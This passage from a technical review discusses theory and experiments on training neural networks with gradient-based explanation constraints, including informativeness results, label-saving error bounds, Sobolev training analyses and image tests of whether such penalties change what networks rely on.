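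The networks in Milli and colleagues' theorem cannot contain such bumps, because a bump needs parallel boundaries close together and all the boundaries in those networks pass through the origin. More generally, bumps use up hidden units, so a network's size limits how many it can contain. Modern networks are large enough to contain many, but this construction gives no reason to think that ordinary training would produce them.

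### When a gradient is informative

The same issue arises when someone tries to learn about a trained model from its explanations. *Informative Post-Hoc Explanations Only Exist for Simple Functions* (Günther, Szabados and colleagues, 2025) shows when an explanation contains any information about a model's other predictions.

Günther and colleagues imagine a person who knows only that the model belongs to some class of functions. The person sees the model's prediction at a point x₀, which rules out every function in the class with a different prediction there. An explanation of that prediction then rules out more functions. They call the explanation informative if it can also rule out some pattern of predictions on a random sample of other points. An earlier version of their definition instead required the explanation to lower the Rademacher complexity, which measures how well a class can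 fit random labels.

A gradient can rule out some functions and still be uninformative. The output of a decision tree is constant between its cuts, so its gradient is zero almost everywhere. A gradient of zero at x₀ excludes the trees with a cut exactly through x₀. But for each excluded tree and any finite sample of other points, a tree with its cut slightly to the side makes the same predictions on that sample and is not excluded.

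For linear functions, the gradient is informative because a prediction and a gradient at a point x₀ determine the function. Günther and colleagues then allow differentiable functions within a distance ε of a linear one. The gradient becomes uninformative, however small ε is, because a tiny ripple around x₀ can give the function any gradient there.

Limiting the size of the gradient does not solve the problem, because the gradient can still change abruptly within the limit. Günther and colleagues proved that gradients are uninformative for continuously differentiable functions with bounded gradients, and for the class of all polynomials. Gradients are informative if both their size and how fast they change between points are limited. They are also informative for polynomials with fixed limits on degree and coefficients.

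The risk score with the curved asthma term −0.4(3s² − 2s³) shows how limiting the derivative's rate of change limits the effect of asthma. The derivative for asthma is zero at s = 0 and s = 1. If it can change by at most β per unit of s, its size can reach at most β/2, at the midpoint. The size of the whole effect is then at most β/4, the area of a triangle with base 1 and height β/2. For the curved term, β is 2.4, so the limit is 0.6, and the actual effect is 0.4. If β were 0.4, the two zero derivatives would guarantee an effect of at most 0.1.

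A developer who penalises gradients therefore also needs some control over how fast they change. In a ReLU network the gradient jumps at every kink, so no finite β exists. Networks with smooth units have a finite β, but it can be very large. Weight decay tends to reduce β, which may be another reason weight decay contributed so much to the results of Ghitu and colleagues.

Günther and colleagues also show that a gradient becomes informative if it is guaranteed to stay about the same throughout a neighbourhood of x₀. Ghitu and colleagues aim for similar control during training by searching around each example. In the two-feature network with bumps, searching at distances greater than ε would reveal that the score depends on x₂.

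More explanations do not help if the class of functions is too flexible. The negative results hold for any finite number of gradients, because a separate ripple can account for each one. Other kinds of explanation have the same problem, including SHAP, an attribution method from game theory that averages a feature's effect over many combinations of the other features. SHAP depends on much more of the function than a gradient does, but it is still uninformative for decision trees unless they have a fixed maximum depth.

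These results rule out a guarantee based on the gradients alone, but they don't show that explanation penalties are useless. In a class as flexible as all differentiable functions, labels at a finite number of points don't determine the predictions at other points either. Networks trained on labels still often predict well, because training favours some of the functions that fit the data over others. A penalty on gradients can change which of these functions training favours.

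Günther and colleagues treat informativeness as a minimum requirement. Their definition counts only functions that a person can rule out with certainty, and they leave probabilistic arguments to future work. The definition also does not measure how much information an explanation contains. Their proofs concern models for tabular data, and they have not extended them to text or language models.

### Slopes as extra data points

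Probability does enter an analysis of gradient matching by Fisher, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Precise asymptotic analysis of Sobolev training for random feature models*. They calculated the average error of a simple network on new data, with and without gradients in training. The network is

f(x) = Σⱼ wⱼ σ(θⱼ·x),

where σ is a fixed function such as the ReLU. It has p hidden units. The vectors θⱼ are random and stay fixed, and training adjusts only the p output weights wⱼ. Researchers call this a random-feature model.

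The target function is φ(θ₀·x), which changes only in the direction θ₀. The training data give the function's value at n random inputs and its slope in each of k random directions. Training minimises the Sobolev loss plus weight decay. Fisher and colleagues considered the limit in which the number of inputs d, the number of examples n and the number of units p grow in fixed proportion, while k stays the same.

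Part of the calculation is not rigorous because it relies on the replica method, a technique from statistical physics that often gives correct answers without a full proof, and on an approximation that Fisher and colleagues support partly with numerical evidence. They checked the predictions against simulated training runs and found close agreement even at moderate sizes such as d = 100. They expect a rigorous proof to be possible because the training problem has a single minimum.

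When a network is trained only on values, with little weight decay, its error on new data peaks at p = n, where it has just enough weights to fit all the training values exactly. An exact fit often requires extreme weights, which give poor predictions elsewhere. With more units, many combinations of weights fit the data, so training can find one with small weights, and the error falls again.

Adding k slopes per example moves the peak to p = (k + 1)n. Each slope therefore uses as much of the network's capacity as an additional data point, as expected from the counting argument. For example, with 1,000 training examples and one slope for each, the peak moves from 1,000 units to 2,000.

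This shift accounts for most of the effect of gradients on the error. The gradients greatly help a network with 1,000 units, where the error would peak without them, but hurt one with 2,000 units, where they move the peak. Strong weight decay flattens both peaks. In general, the gradients helped to predict values when the network had few parameters relative to the amount of data. When it had many, they never improved on training with values alone, and in the main example they made the predictions slightly worse.

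Surprisingly, training on slopes did not always improve predictions of slopes either. With weak weight decay, it made these predictions worse when the network was just large enough to fit all the training data. In the main example, it helped again in much larger networks, but for a different target function it still made them worse in such networks if the training set was large.

The comparison so far ignores the effort of obtaining slopes. Fisher and colleagues also considered the case in which each slope takes as much effort to obtain as another value, as it does when someone estimates slopes from nearby values. In that case, for the same total effort, more values gave better value predictions than any number of slopes. One slope per example still improved slope predictions in small networks, but additional slopes made them worse in slightly larger ones.

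These results may not apply to practical networks, for two reasons. First, the random-feature model makes poor use of gradients. Every gradient of the target is parallel to θ₀, so a learner given the form of the target could find that direction from a single complete gradient. But the random-feature model cannot adjust its hidden units to that direction. In the limit that Fisher and colleagues study, it can learn only the linear part of the target, whatever data it receives.

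Second, the slopes contain little information about θ₀ because the directions are random. In a space with 1,000 dimensions, the cosine of the angle between θ₀ and a random direction is typically about 0.03, so the two are almost perpendicular. Some practical methods choose the directions from the data instead, and Fisher and colleagues cite one where this improved predictions.

Large networks did benefit from gradients in the first experiment of Czarnecki and colleagues, which used functions of only two inputs. Fisher and colleagues point out that two inputs is far from the high-dimensional limit they analysed. They add that many scientific applications have far fewer examples than input dimensions, because each example requires a simulation that takes a lot of computation, and that this shortage of examples may also explain why gradients help there.

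Other recent theory leaves open how much data gradients save in practical networks. *Generalization Guarantees for Multi-Input Neural Operator Learning in Sobolev Spaces* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) studies neural operators, networks that take whole functions as inputs and are often used to solve differential equations. It proves upper limits on the error for training with and without derivatives. Both limits shrink at the same rate, roughly as a power of the logarithm of the number of training examples. The limit for training with derivatives also covers errors in the derivatives, but it does not show that the network needs fewer examples.

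## How gradient constraints reduce the labelled data needed

A developer usually needs only a model with low error on new data, trained with few labels, and rarely needs to determine a function exactly. In *Learning with Explanation Constraints*, Pukdee, Sam and colleagues (2023) treat an explanation as a constraint that rules out some of the models a learner could choose. They use Rademacher complexity to estimate how many labels it takes to choose among the rest.

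### Constraints and the models they leave

In this framework, an explanation is any function g(h, x) that takes a model h and an input x and returns a list of numbers, such as the input gradient. For each input, a constraint set C(x) contains the acceptable explanations. A mask on the asthma feature corresponds to the set of gradients whose asthma entry is zero. A clinician could instead require a positive asthma entry. If the reference is a target model, the set can contain all gradients within a distance τ of the target's.

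A surrogate loss φ(h, x) measures how badly the model h violates the constraint at x, and is zero when g(h, x) lies in C(x). An explanation penalty adds the average of φ to the training loss. Pukdee and colleagues instead restrict the hypothesis class H to the models whose average φ over the input distribution is at most τ. This smaller class is written H(τ). The tolerance τ allows for references that are slightly wrong.

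The learner has n labelled examples and k explained examples, which do not need labels. From the models whose average φ on the explained examples is at most τ, it picks the one with the fewest errors on the labelled examples.

### The error bound

To calculate the Rademacher complexity of a class, draw n inputs, give each a random sign σᵢ of +1 or −1, and find the function in the class that agrees best with the signs:

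Rₙ(H) = E[ max over h in H of (1/n) Σᵢ σᵢ h(xᵢ) ].

A class that can produce every pattern of +1 and −1 has complexity 1, while a class with a single function has complexity 0 because the random signs average out. A class that fits random labels well can also fit chance patterns in a small training set, so low training error is weak evidence of low error on new data.

The main theorem of Pukdee and colleagues states that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the chosen model ĥ satisfies

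err(ĥ) ≤ err(h*(τ − ε)) + 2Rₙ(H(τ + ε)) + 2√(ln(4/δ)/2n),

ε = 2R_k(G) + √(ln(4/δ)/2k).

Here err is the error rate on new data, and h*(τ − ε) is the most accurate model in the class H(τ − ε). G is the set of functions φ(h, ·), one for each model h.

The number ε bounds the gap between the average φ on the k explained examples and the true average, for every model in H. A model that passes the test on the examples may therefore have a true average as high as τ + ε, which is why the second term contains the larger class H(τ + ε). A model is certain to pass only if its true average is at most τ − ε, so the first term compares ĥ with the best model in the smaller class H(τ − ε). Adding explained examples shrinks ε and brings both classes closer to H(τ), while adding labelled examples shrinks the last two terms.

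Without explanations, the first two terms are err(h*) + 2Rₙ(H), where h* is the best model in the whole class. A constraint lowers the second term but may raise the first, because it can exclude h*. In the earlier pneumonia example, a weight of −0.4 on asthma fits the labels best, and a weight w raises the prediction loss by ½(w + 0.4)². If the constraint limits the weight to between −τ and τ, the best remaining model has an extra loss of 0.08 for τ = 0, 0.02 for τ = 0.2 and none for τ = 0.4.

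Pukdee and colleagues combine the two effects into a measure of how good a constraint is, assuming unlimited explained examples:

goodness = [Rₙ(H) − Rₙ(H(τ))] + [err(h*) − err(h*(τ))].

The first bracket shrinks as n grows, while the second is never positive and does not depend on n. Suppose that a constraint lowers the complexity from 2/√n to 0.5/√n but excludes the best model, which lowers accuracy by two percentage points. Its goodness is 1.5/√n − 0.02, which is positive below 5,625 labelled examples and negative above. This agrees with the distillation experiments of Srinivas and Fleuret, where matching gradients improved results with little data and worsened them with the full data set.

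The theorem applies to new data from the same source as the training data. A mask on a shortcut may reduce the labels needed, but its main benefit appears only when the test data come from a different distribution, which the theorem does not cover.

### How many explained examples

The number of explained examples needed depends on the constraint. For a linear model, one explained example is enough to check whether the model satisfies a gradient constraint everywhere. If the constraint requires the model to agree with a noisy classifier's outputs, R_k(G) is half of R_k(H), so checking it takes about as many explained examples as ordinary learning takes labelled ones. These examples may still be easier to get, because the noisy classifier can produce an output for any unlabelled input.

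Masks drawn by people are harder to analyse because they are known only for annotated inputs. If masks for different inputs had nothing in common, a finite number of them would not show what the constraint requires on other inputs. Pukdee and colleagues therefore assume that some known class of functions, such as two-layer networks, can approximate φ. The more complex that class, the more examples with explanations the bound requires.

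For realistic numbers of explanations, ε can be large. With k = 150 and δ = 0.05, the second part of ε alone is 0.12 for a surrogate loss between 0 and 1. If τ is smaller than ε, the class H(τ − ε) is empty and the theorem gives no guarantee. A separate theorem covers τ = 0, but only if some model labels every input correctly and satisfies every constraint.

### Linear models

Consider linear models h(x) = w·x whose weight vector w has length at most B, and inputs spread evenly over a sphere of radius 1 in d dimensions. The constraint limits the angle between w and the weights w′ of a target model to at most τ radians.

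Let v be the sum of the inputs multiplied by their random signs. The model that best fits the random labels maximises w·v. Without a gradient constraint, w can point along v, and w·v is then B times the length of v. That length is about √n, so dividing by n gives the usual bound of B/√n.

With the constraint, w has to stay in a narrow cone around w′. In many dimensions, v is almost perpendicular to w′, so the best the learner can do is tilt w towards v by the angle τ. This captures only a fraction sin τ of the length of v. The exact result of Pukdee and colleagues also covers the cases where v is not perpendicular:

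Rₙ(H(τ)) ≤ (B/√n) × [p·sin τ + (1 − p)/2], with p = erf(√d·sin τ/√2).

The error function erf gives the probability p that v lies within an angle τ of perpendicular to w′. For τ = 0.1, or about six degrees, the factor in square brackets is 0.23 with d = 100 and 0.10 with d = 10,000. Since the bound falls with the square root of n, reaching the same value of the complexity term takes about 1/19 of the labels needed without this factor when d = 100, and about 1/100 when d = 10,000.

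The formula is loose when τ is small because it allows w to align perfectly with v in half of the cases outside the band around the perpendicular, although v is usually only slightly outside the band. The table compares the formula's factor with an approximate value calculated directly from the same inputs.

| Angle τ | d = 100, formula | d = 100, direct | d = 10,000, formula | d = 10,000, direct |
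|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.30 | 0.29 | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| 0.1 | 0.23 | 0.11 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| 0.01 | 0.46 | 0.045 | 0.17 | 0.011 |
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.040 | 0.50 | 0.004 |

With a perfect reference, only the length of w remains unknown, and the direct values give a factor of about 0.4/√d, whereas the formula gives 1/2. The direct values also show that a tighter constraint is never worse than a looser one, although the formula implies that it can be.

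The whole error bound improves less than the complexity term, because the bound's last term does not depend on the constraint. With B = 1, d = 10,000, n = 1,000 and δ = 0.05, the constraint lowers 2Rₙ from 0.063 to 0.006. With the last term added, the bound falls from 0.149 to 0.100. The complexity term matters more when B is large. The error bound is for models that output a class, while the linear result is for numerical scores. Combining them rigorously requires a loss that changes gradually with the score.

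The saving also depends on how the inputs are distributed. If they vary mainly along w′, v lies close to w′ or points the opposite way. The constraint then rules out only the opposite direction, which halves the complexity. If the inputs are nearly perpendicular to w′, many very different models fit a few labels, and the constraint rules out most of them.

### Two-layer networks

The result for neural networks covers two-layer networks with m hidden ReLU units,

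h(x) = Σⱼ wⱼ max(uⱼ·x, 0),

where each uⱼ has length 1 and the sizes of the output weights wⱼ add up to at most B. Let C be a number such that the average squared length of an input is at most C². If the model's gradient differs from the target's by at most τ at almost every input, then

Rₙ(H(τ)) ≤ 3τmC/√n.

The usual bound for these networks is 2BC/√n. The new bound is smaller if τ is below 2B/(3m), which is two thirds of the largest possible average weight per unit. With B = 10 and m = 100, τ must be below about 0.067.

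Like the reconstruction method of Milli and colleagues, the proof isolates one hidden unit at a time, using the vector wⱼuⱼ that unit j adds to the gradient on one side of its boundary. Pukdee and colleagues assume that there are many more input features than hidden units, and that every region between the boundaries has positive probability. Each boundary then has some inputs that activate only its units in the model and the target. On those inputs, the two networks' gradients differ by the difference between the output weights if both networks have the boundary, and by the unit's whole weight if only one does. Either difference can be at most τ. The model therefore has to match the boundary of every target unit with a weight above τ, and match that weight to within τ. Any unit in the model whose boundary is not in the target has a weight of at most τ.

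The remaining models nearly match the target. Like the target, they output zero when the input is zero, and their gradients differ from the target's by at most τ everywhere, so their outputs differ from the target's by at most τ times the length of the input. With τ = 0.067 and inputs of length 1, every allowed network's scores are within 0.067 of the target's before the learner sees any labels. The complexity therefore cannot exceed τC, however many labels there are. The theorem's bound is lower than this only when n exceeds 9m², which is 90,000 labels for 100 hidden units.

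The constraint therefore saves labels by using information already in the target. A developer with an accurate target could almost use it as it is. If the target relies on a shortcut, so does every model in the class, and labels can correct that reliance only within the tolerance τ.

A constraint on the average gradient difference would leave the model more freedom, but the theorem does not cover it. For example, a target might have one hidden unit of weight 1, and a model might be identical except that its boundary is rotated by 0.1 radians. If inputs are equally likely in all directions, the gradients differ by 1 on about 3% of inputs, where only one of the two units is active. The average difference is about 0.08, so the model meets an average constraint with τ = 0.1 but violates the theorem's condition. Pukdee and colleagues leave average constraints for future work.

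No finite sample can confirm that a constraint holds almost everywhere. In *Everywhere Learning*, Boero, Hounie and colleagues (2026) studied such constraints in general, without applying them to explanations. They point out that a model can satisfy a constraint on average and still violate it systematically in some region. In one of their examples, a learner must choose the largest number that does not exceed any possible value of a random quantity x between 0 and 1. The right answer is 0, but the learner sees only N samples and chooses the smallest. If x is spread evenly, the learner's answer is typically about 1/N. If values near zero are so rare that x falls below a small number s with probability e^(−1/s), the answer is about 0.14 for a thousand samples and still 0.07 for a million.

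Boero and colleagues show that learning can be arbitrarily slow when rare inputs have a large effect on the best solution. They address this by allowing the constraint to be violated at a few points where it conflicts most with the main objective. For gradient constraints, this could do more harm than good, because those points may be the ones where the model relies on a shortcut.

### Training with a constraint

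The learner in the theorem has to solve a constrained problem, which is difficult for neural networks. Adding λ times the average φ to the loss is simpler, but each update then requires the gradients of both terms. In Pukdee and colleagues' experiments, computing the gradient of a penalty on input gradients took 2.5 times as long as computing the gradient of the prediction loss.

They propose a method that alternates between two models. It starts by training a model on the labels alone, then repeats two steps:

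1. Train a second model to reproduce the first model's outputs on unlabelled inputs, with a penalty if its average φ on the explained examples exceeds τ. This approximates the nearest model that satisfies the constraint.
2. Retrain the first model on the labelled examples and on the second model's outputs for the unlabelled inputs.

Only the first step involves φ, so the developer can give that step its own learning rate and number of updates. The penalty also stops once the average φ reaches τ, whereas a direct penalty keeps pushing φ towards zero. The second model can be smaller than the first. When the target had 100 hidden units, second models with six or eight units worked about as well as slightly larger ones, but performance fell sharply with two or four.

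The first model receives only the second model's outputs, not the constraint itself. It can therefore keep a shortcut that agrees with the genuine feature in all the unlabelled data, as can a student model that matches only a teacher's outputs. To prevent this, the alternating method needs unlabelled data in which the shortcut and the genuine feature sometimes disagree.

Tao and Shokri (2025), in *Machine Learning from Explanations*, also separate the two objectives. They argue that the gradients of the prediction loss and the explanation penalty can point in opposite directions and trap training in a poor solution. The two gradients cancel at any minimum of the summed loss, so opposition alone is not a fault, but it can slow training before that minimum is reached.

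One method uses a small region of each image that is enough to justify the label. The first step trains the whole network on the labels. The second step blanks out everything outside the region in a copy of the image, computes the network's internal features for that copy, and trains an added linear layer to turn the full image's features into the copy's. Updating only this layer keeps the second step from undoing the first step's training.

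In one experiment, networks were trained to tell drawings of foxes, with triangular heads, from drawings of cats, with round heads, and then tested on plain triangles and circles. The table gives the average accuracy, in per cent, of 30 networks trained on equal numbers of fox and cat drawings.

| Training images | Labels only | 2017 penalty | Two-step method |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 58.7 | 61.6 | 77.2 |
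| 100 | 62.3 | 60.6 | 81.3 |
| 500 | 76.4 | 79.5 | 89.0 |
| 1,000 | 84.6 | 82.2 | 91.6 |

The two-step method did about as well with 50 images as training on labels alone did with 500. Each of the 50 images also had a marked region, so the saving in annotation work is less than tenfold. The advantage disappeared with 1,000 images when 90% belonged to one class. The 2017 penalty did not consistently improve on labels alone. Tao and Shokri attribute this partly to the penalty discouraging wrong reasons rather than teaching the right one.

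Heo, Piratla and colleagues (2023) argue in *Use perturbations when learning from explanations* that penalties on local explanations work only if the model is strongly smoothed, which lowers its performance. They instead use the mask to define input changes that should not affect the output, and train the model to be robust to them. Ghitu and colleagues address the same weakness by searching around each example.

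### Tests with exact and noisy gradients

Pukdee and colleagues first tested the alternating method on artificial problems with 100 input features. They generated a random target function, labelled inputs with it, and gave the learner 20 exact gradients and 1,000 unlabelled inputs. They compared the method with training on labels alone, with a direct penalty, and with self-training, in which a model learns from its own predictions on unlabelled inputs.

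For a linear target, both methods that used gradients had much lower errors than training on labels alone. For a two-layer network with ten hidden units, the alternating method was the most accurate when labels were scarce. With more labels, self-training, which uses no gradients, matched it. The alternating method also brought the model's gradients closest to the target's on new inputs, while the direct penalty did not generalise as well from the 20 explained inputs.

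When the researchers added a lot of noise to the reference gradients, the direct penalty performed poorly, but the alternating method still performed well. They also compared two kinds of reference, gradients and noisy outputs. Noisy outputs helped when there were few labels but not when there were many. With slightly noisy gradients, the direct penalty beat training on labels alone when labels were scarce and matched it otherwise.

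In the linear theorem, the benefit of a gradient constraint grows with the number of features, but in experiments with two-layer networks the benefit shrank as the number of features grew, and the methods performed similarly in high dimensions. Pukdee and colleagues suggest that gradients with more components are harder to match. The theorem does not cover this difficulty because it assumes that the learner finds the best model within the constraint.

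Two further tests used real text and much weaker references. The tasks were to identify spam among YouTube comments and to judge whether Yelp reviews are positive. Both come from *WRENCH* (2021), a benchmark for learning from weak labellers, which are simple rules that label some examples and leave the rest unlabelled. For example, a rule might label a review as positive if it contains "delicious".

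Such a rule has no useful derivative, because a word is either present or absent. *Losses over Labels* (Sam and Kolter, 2022) solves this by giving each word a probability q of being present. The probability that the rule votes "positive" is then the q of "delicious", so its derivative is 1 with respect to that q and 0 with respect to any other word's. The method penalises the model if its derivative for "delicious" is below a chosen threshold. Unlike the 2017 penalty, which specifies only what the model should ignore, this reference specifies what it should use.

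Sam and Kolter used these losses to train models without labels. On a news classification task, their method was 83.4% accurate with all the unlabelled data, compared with 82.7% for the best alternative. With only 100 unlabelled examples, the figures were 63.2% and 54.7%. The larger gap fits the idea that gradients help most when data are scarce, but the methods also combined the rules differently. With all the unlabelled data, their method was the most accurate of six on the YouTube dataset, at 94.2%, and the least accurate on the Yelp dataset, at 75.9%.

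Pukdee and colleagues used the gradient of a single rule as the reference and varied the number of labels. The learner also had 150 examples with explanations and 500 unlabelled examples. Averaged over 40 runs, the alternating method was more accurate than training on labels alone, the direct penalty and self-training for most of the label counts tested. The reference was noisy and covered only two features, so this experiment is better evidence of practical value than the tests with exact gradients.

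The comparison put the direct penalty at a disadvantage in two ways. The direct penalty did not use the unlabelled data, although the alternating method also did better than a version of the penalty followed by self-training. It also lacked the 2017 loss's weight decay, which Ghitu and colleagues found essential to many such methods. All these tests used small networks with ten hidden units. The test data came from the same source as the training data, so the tests measure savings in labels, not resistance to shortcuts.

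### Beyond the size of the class

It is uncertain how far the size of the hypothesis class explains large networks' need for labels. Nagarajan and Kolter (2019), in *Uniform convergence may be unable to explain generalization in deep learning*, trained five-layer networks on handwritten digits and compared their test errors with several published bounds. The errors fell as the training set grew, but the bounds rose. Nagarajan and Kolter also constructed cases in which a trained network has almost no error, yet every uniform convergence bound is close to 100%, even if the class contains only the accurate networks that training can produce. They do not rule out useful bounds for networks trained with explicit regularisation such as weight decay, and an explanation penalty is also a form of regularisation.

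Whether gradient constraints reduce the number of labels a real network needs is still under discussion. *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* (2026) explains that a guarantee covering every possible data distribution requires a simple model class, but that a complex class can still work well on particular distributions. A constraint can therefore reduce the labels needed for a guarantee without reducing the number a real network needs. In Fisher and colleagues' exact calculations for random-feature models, gradients did not improve value predictions when the network was large, which supports this caution.

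Other theories measure what the extra feedback reveals instead of how much it shrinks the class. *CoT Information* (Altabaa, Montasser and Lafferty, 2025) studies models that learn from worked steps as well as final answers. Getting the error below a small value e from answers alone takes a number of examples proportional to 1/e, because a model that is wrong on a fraction e of inputs gives a wrong answer only about once in 1/e examples. Wrong steps can expose such a model sooner. The paper therefore replaces e with I = −ln(1 − s), where s is how often the steps or the answer differ from the correct ones for the hardest model to detect among those with an error above e. If e is 1% and even that model differs on half of the inputs, I is 0.69 and learning takes about 1/69 as many examples. The saving disappears if a wrong model's steps usually match the correct ones.

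The largest theoretical saving comes from a setting in which a teacher names features. The learner justifies each prediction by pointing to an earlier example. If the prediction is wrong, the teacher gives the right label and a feature that distinguishes the new example from the earlier one. For instance, if the learner calls a horse a zebra because it resembles an earlier zebra, the teacher says the new animal has no stripes. *Robust Learning from Discriminative Feature Feedback* (2020) gives methods for this setting that tolerate some wrong answers from the teacher.

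*Discriminative Feature Feedback with General Teacher Classes* (Bar Oz, Lechner and Sabato, 2025) constructs a problem in which the best learner makes at most one mistake with feature feedback, while no finite limit on mistakes exists with labels alone. This result assumes a teacher who always follows the rules. When learning from labels, if a problem has a finite mistake limit with every label correct, some method can also handle occasional wrong labels, with its extra mistakes per example shrinking towards zero over time. The paper proves that feature feedback has no such general guarantee, so a problem that is very easy with perfect explanations can become hard when a few are wrong, although suitable methods exist for some problems.

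## Image experiments on whether behaviour changes

Pukdee and colleagues measured how many labels a gradient constraint saves when the test data resemble the training data. Testing whether an explanation penalty changes what a network relies on requires test data from a different distribution than the training data. Even then, a higher score does not show that the references caused the improvement, because Ghitu and colleagues traced much of the benefit of earlier penalties to weight decay. Researchers can check by replacing the references with random ones. If the network improves just as much, the information in the references was not the cause.

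### Random cues in visual question answering

Shrestha, Kafle and Kanan (2020), in *A negative case analysis of visual grounding methods for VQA*, ran this control on visual question answering, in which a network picks an answer to a question about a photograph. The shortcut is the wording of the question, which often predicts the answer. In the VQA-CPv2 data set, the common answers to each type of question differ between the training and test data, so a network that ignores the photograph does badly on the test. For example, "no" is more common than "yes" in training but less common in the test.

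Shrestha and colleagues studied two explanation penalties from 2019, HINT and SCR. Both measure how sensitive an answer is to each region of the photograph by summing the derivatives of the answer's probability with respect to the region's features. HINT penalises the network when it ranks the regions differently from the way people do. SCR penalises it when an unimportant region affects the correct answer more than an important one does, or when the region that matters most for the correct answer affects a wrong answer even more.

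The researchers trained networks with human cues, with random cues, and with inverted cues that favoured the regions people considered least relevant. The table gives percentage accuracy on the shifted test. The same network without either penalty scored 40.1%.

| Cues | HINT | SCR |
|---|---|---|
| Human | 48.2 | 49.1 |
| Inverted | 48.0 | 49.2 |
| Random, fixed | 48.1 | 49.1 |
| Random, redrawn on every pass through the data | 48.1 | 49.2 |

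The differences between the kinds of cue were not statistically significant. Nearly all of the gain came from yes/no questions, where HINT raised accuracy from 41.1% to 65.2% with human cues and to about 67% with random ones. On questions with numeric answers, many of which require finding and counting objects, accuracy stayed below 14% with either kind of cue.

The penalties also lowered accuracy on the training data, from 84.0% to between 69.6% and 75.9%. They lowered test accuracy by three to five points on a related data set without the shift in answers. Shrestha and colleagues concluded that the penalties helped by making the network rely less on which answers were common in training. To test this, they tried a penalty that uses no image cues and pushes the score of every answer towards zero. With this penalty applied to only 1% of the training data, the network reached 48.9% accuracy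 on the shifted test.

Human cues improved the explanations slightly. The rank correlation between HINT's sensitivities and human attention was 0.10 with human cues, 0.05 to 0.06 with random cues and 0.01 without the penalty. But even with human cues, the most sensitive region was not among the three most relevant regions for 70% of the correct answers.

Quintin Pope suggested another mechanism in his *Alignment Papers Roundup* (2022). He guessed that random masks keep the input gradients small, which makes the network's output change more smoothly. This is plausible for HINT. No network can match a random ranking that changes on every pass, but if the penalty grows with the gap between wrongly ordered sensitivities, the network can reduce the penalty by making all the sensitivities small. Shrestha and colleagues did not report gradient sizes. Their zero-score penalty worked about as well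 without using input gradients, so the gain does not require constraining the gradients directly.

Reich and Schultz (2024), in *Uncovering the Full Potential of Visual Grounding Methods in VQA*, argue that such tests often don't evaluate the human cues fairly. The networks receive features from an automatic image-recognition system, and these features frequently lack the object the question is about. Even a cue that marks the right region then directs the network to the wrong information. Reich and Schultz found that the methods can be much more effective when the relevant information is present in both training and testing.

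### When human cues beat random ones

Ying, Hase and Bansal (2022), in *VisFIS*, kept the random control but combined four training objectives, each of which uses a mask of the relevant regions:

- Sufficiency hides everything outside the mask and trains the network to give the correct answer anyway.
- Uncertainty hides everything inside the mask and trains the network to give all answers the same probability.
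- Invariance penalises attribution outside the mask, as the 2017 loss does.
- Alignment trains the network's attributions to match the human importance scores.

Sufficiency and uncertainty change the inputs that the network sees in training, while invariance and alignment constrain its explanations.

Their main tests used CLEVR-XAI, a set of computer-generated scenes with exact masks for every question. On a shifted test, the combined method raised accuracy from 36.8% to 43.8% with correct masks and lowered it to 33.3% with random ones. On two data sets of real photographs, human cues raised accuracy by 3.1 and 2.5 points, while random cues lowered it. A larger pretrained network gained only 1.1 points on CLEVR-XAI.

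However, random masks are not a neutral control for this method. Under the sufficiency objective, a random mask may hide the object the question is about, so the network has to learn the answer from irrelevant regions. Ying and colleagues therefore also randomised the masks for one objective at a time. The table gives percentage accuracy on the shifted CLEVR-XAI test.

| Objective | Used alone, correct masks | All four objectives, random masks for this one |
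|---|---|---|
| Sufficiency | 40.9 | 36.7 |
| Uncertainty | 38.3 | 41.9 |
| Alignment | 41.6 | 39.6 |
| Invariance | 38.9 | 44.2 |

Using random masks for sufficiency removed the entire gain. Using them for alignment removed more than half of it, which is evidence that constraining explanations can improve behaviour. Using them for invariance did not reduce the gain, so this objective, the one most like the 2017 loss, contributed nothing that depended on where people had marked the image. Some of the benefit of sufficiency also needs no annotation, since hiding a different random set of regions each time raised accuracy to 39.1%.

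Ying and colleagues argue that an explanation's plausibility, meaning its agreement with human cues, helps only when the explanation is also faithful. They sorted about four million predictions by the plausibility and faithfulness of their explanations. They measured faithfulness by keeping only the highlighted regions, or removing them, and recording how much the network's confidence changed. When explanations were highly faithful, the network was right about 90% of the time at maximum plausibility and about 12.5% of the time at minimum plausibility. When explanations were unfaithful, plausibility had almost no relation to accuracy.

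This correlation holds across individual predictions but not across whole networks, where the correlation between average plausibility and accuracy was only 0.14. The combined method was the most accurate, but its explanations agreed less with the human cues than those from ordinary training did (rank correlations of 0.23 and 0.29).

The researchers also checked whether measures of right reasoning could replace testing on shifted data. These measures included accuracy when only the relevant regions are visible and stability when irrelevant regions change. Accuracy on ordinary test data had a correlation of 0.86 with accuracy on shifted data. Predictions that also used the reasoning measures did no better, with a correlation of 0.85.

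### Chest X-rays

Viviano, Simpson and colleagues (2019) tested the link between explanations and behaviour on medical images in *Saliency is a Possible Red Herring When Diagnosing Poor Generalization*. One task was to detect pneumonia from X-rays, which can be taken front to back or back to front. In the training data, 90% of the patients with pneumonia were X-rayed from one direction, and in the test data most were X-rayed from the other. The second task was to detect an enlarged heart. The images came from two sources, and the link between source and diagnosis was also reversed in the test data.

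For pneumonia, the masks were boxes experts drew around the signs of disease. For the heart task, the mask was just a circle that excluded the edges of the image. The table compares five ways of training. Overlap is the area shared by the mask and the pixels with the largest input gradients, divided by the total area the two cover. All results are averages over ten runs on the shifted test.

| Training | Pneumonia AUC | Pneumonia overlap | Heart AUC | Heart overlap |
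|---|---|---|---|---|
| Labels only | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.70 | 0.40 |
| 2017 penalty | 0.21 | 0.11 | 0.57 | 0.38 |
| GradMask | 0.49 | 0.17 | 0.74 | 0.57 |
| Masked images only | 0.56 | 0.07 | 0.77 | 0.38 |
| ActDiff | 0.68 | 0.08 | 0.73 | 0.62 |

GradMask penalises the gradient of the difference between the two class scores with respect to the pixels outside the mask. ActDiff shuffles the pixels outside the mask in a copy of each image, and trains the network to have similar internal activations for the copy and the original.

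On the pneumonia task, ActDiff raised the AUC from well below chance to 0.68, although its explanations overlapped slightly less with the masks than those of the ordinarily trained network. GradMask had the best explanations but performed at chance. On the heart task, both methods improved the AUC and the overlap, but the network trained only on masked images had the highest AUC and no better overlap than the ordinarily trained network.

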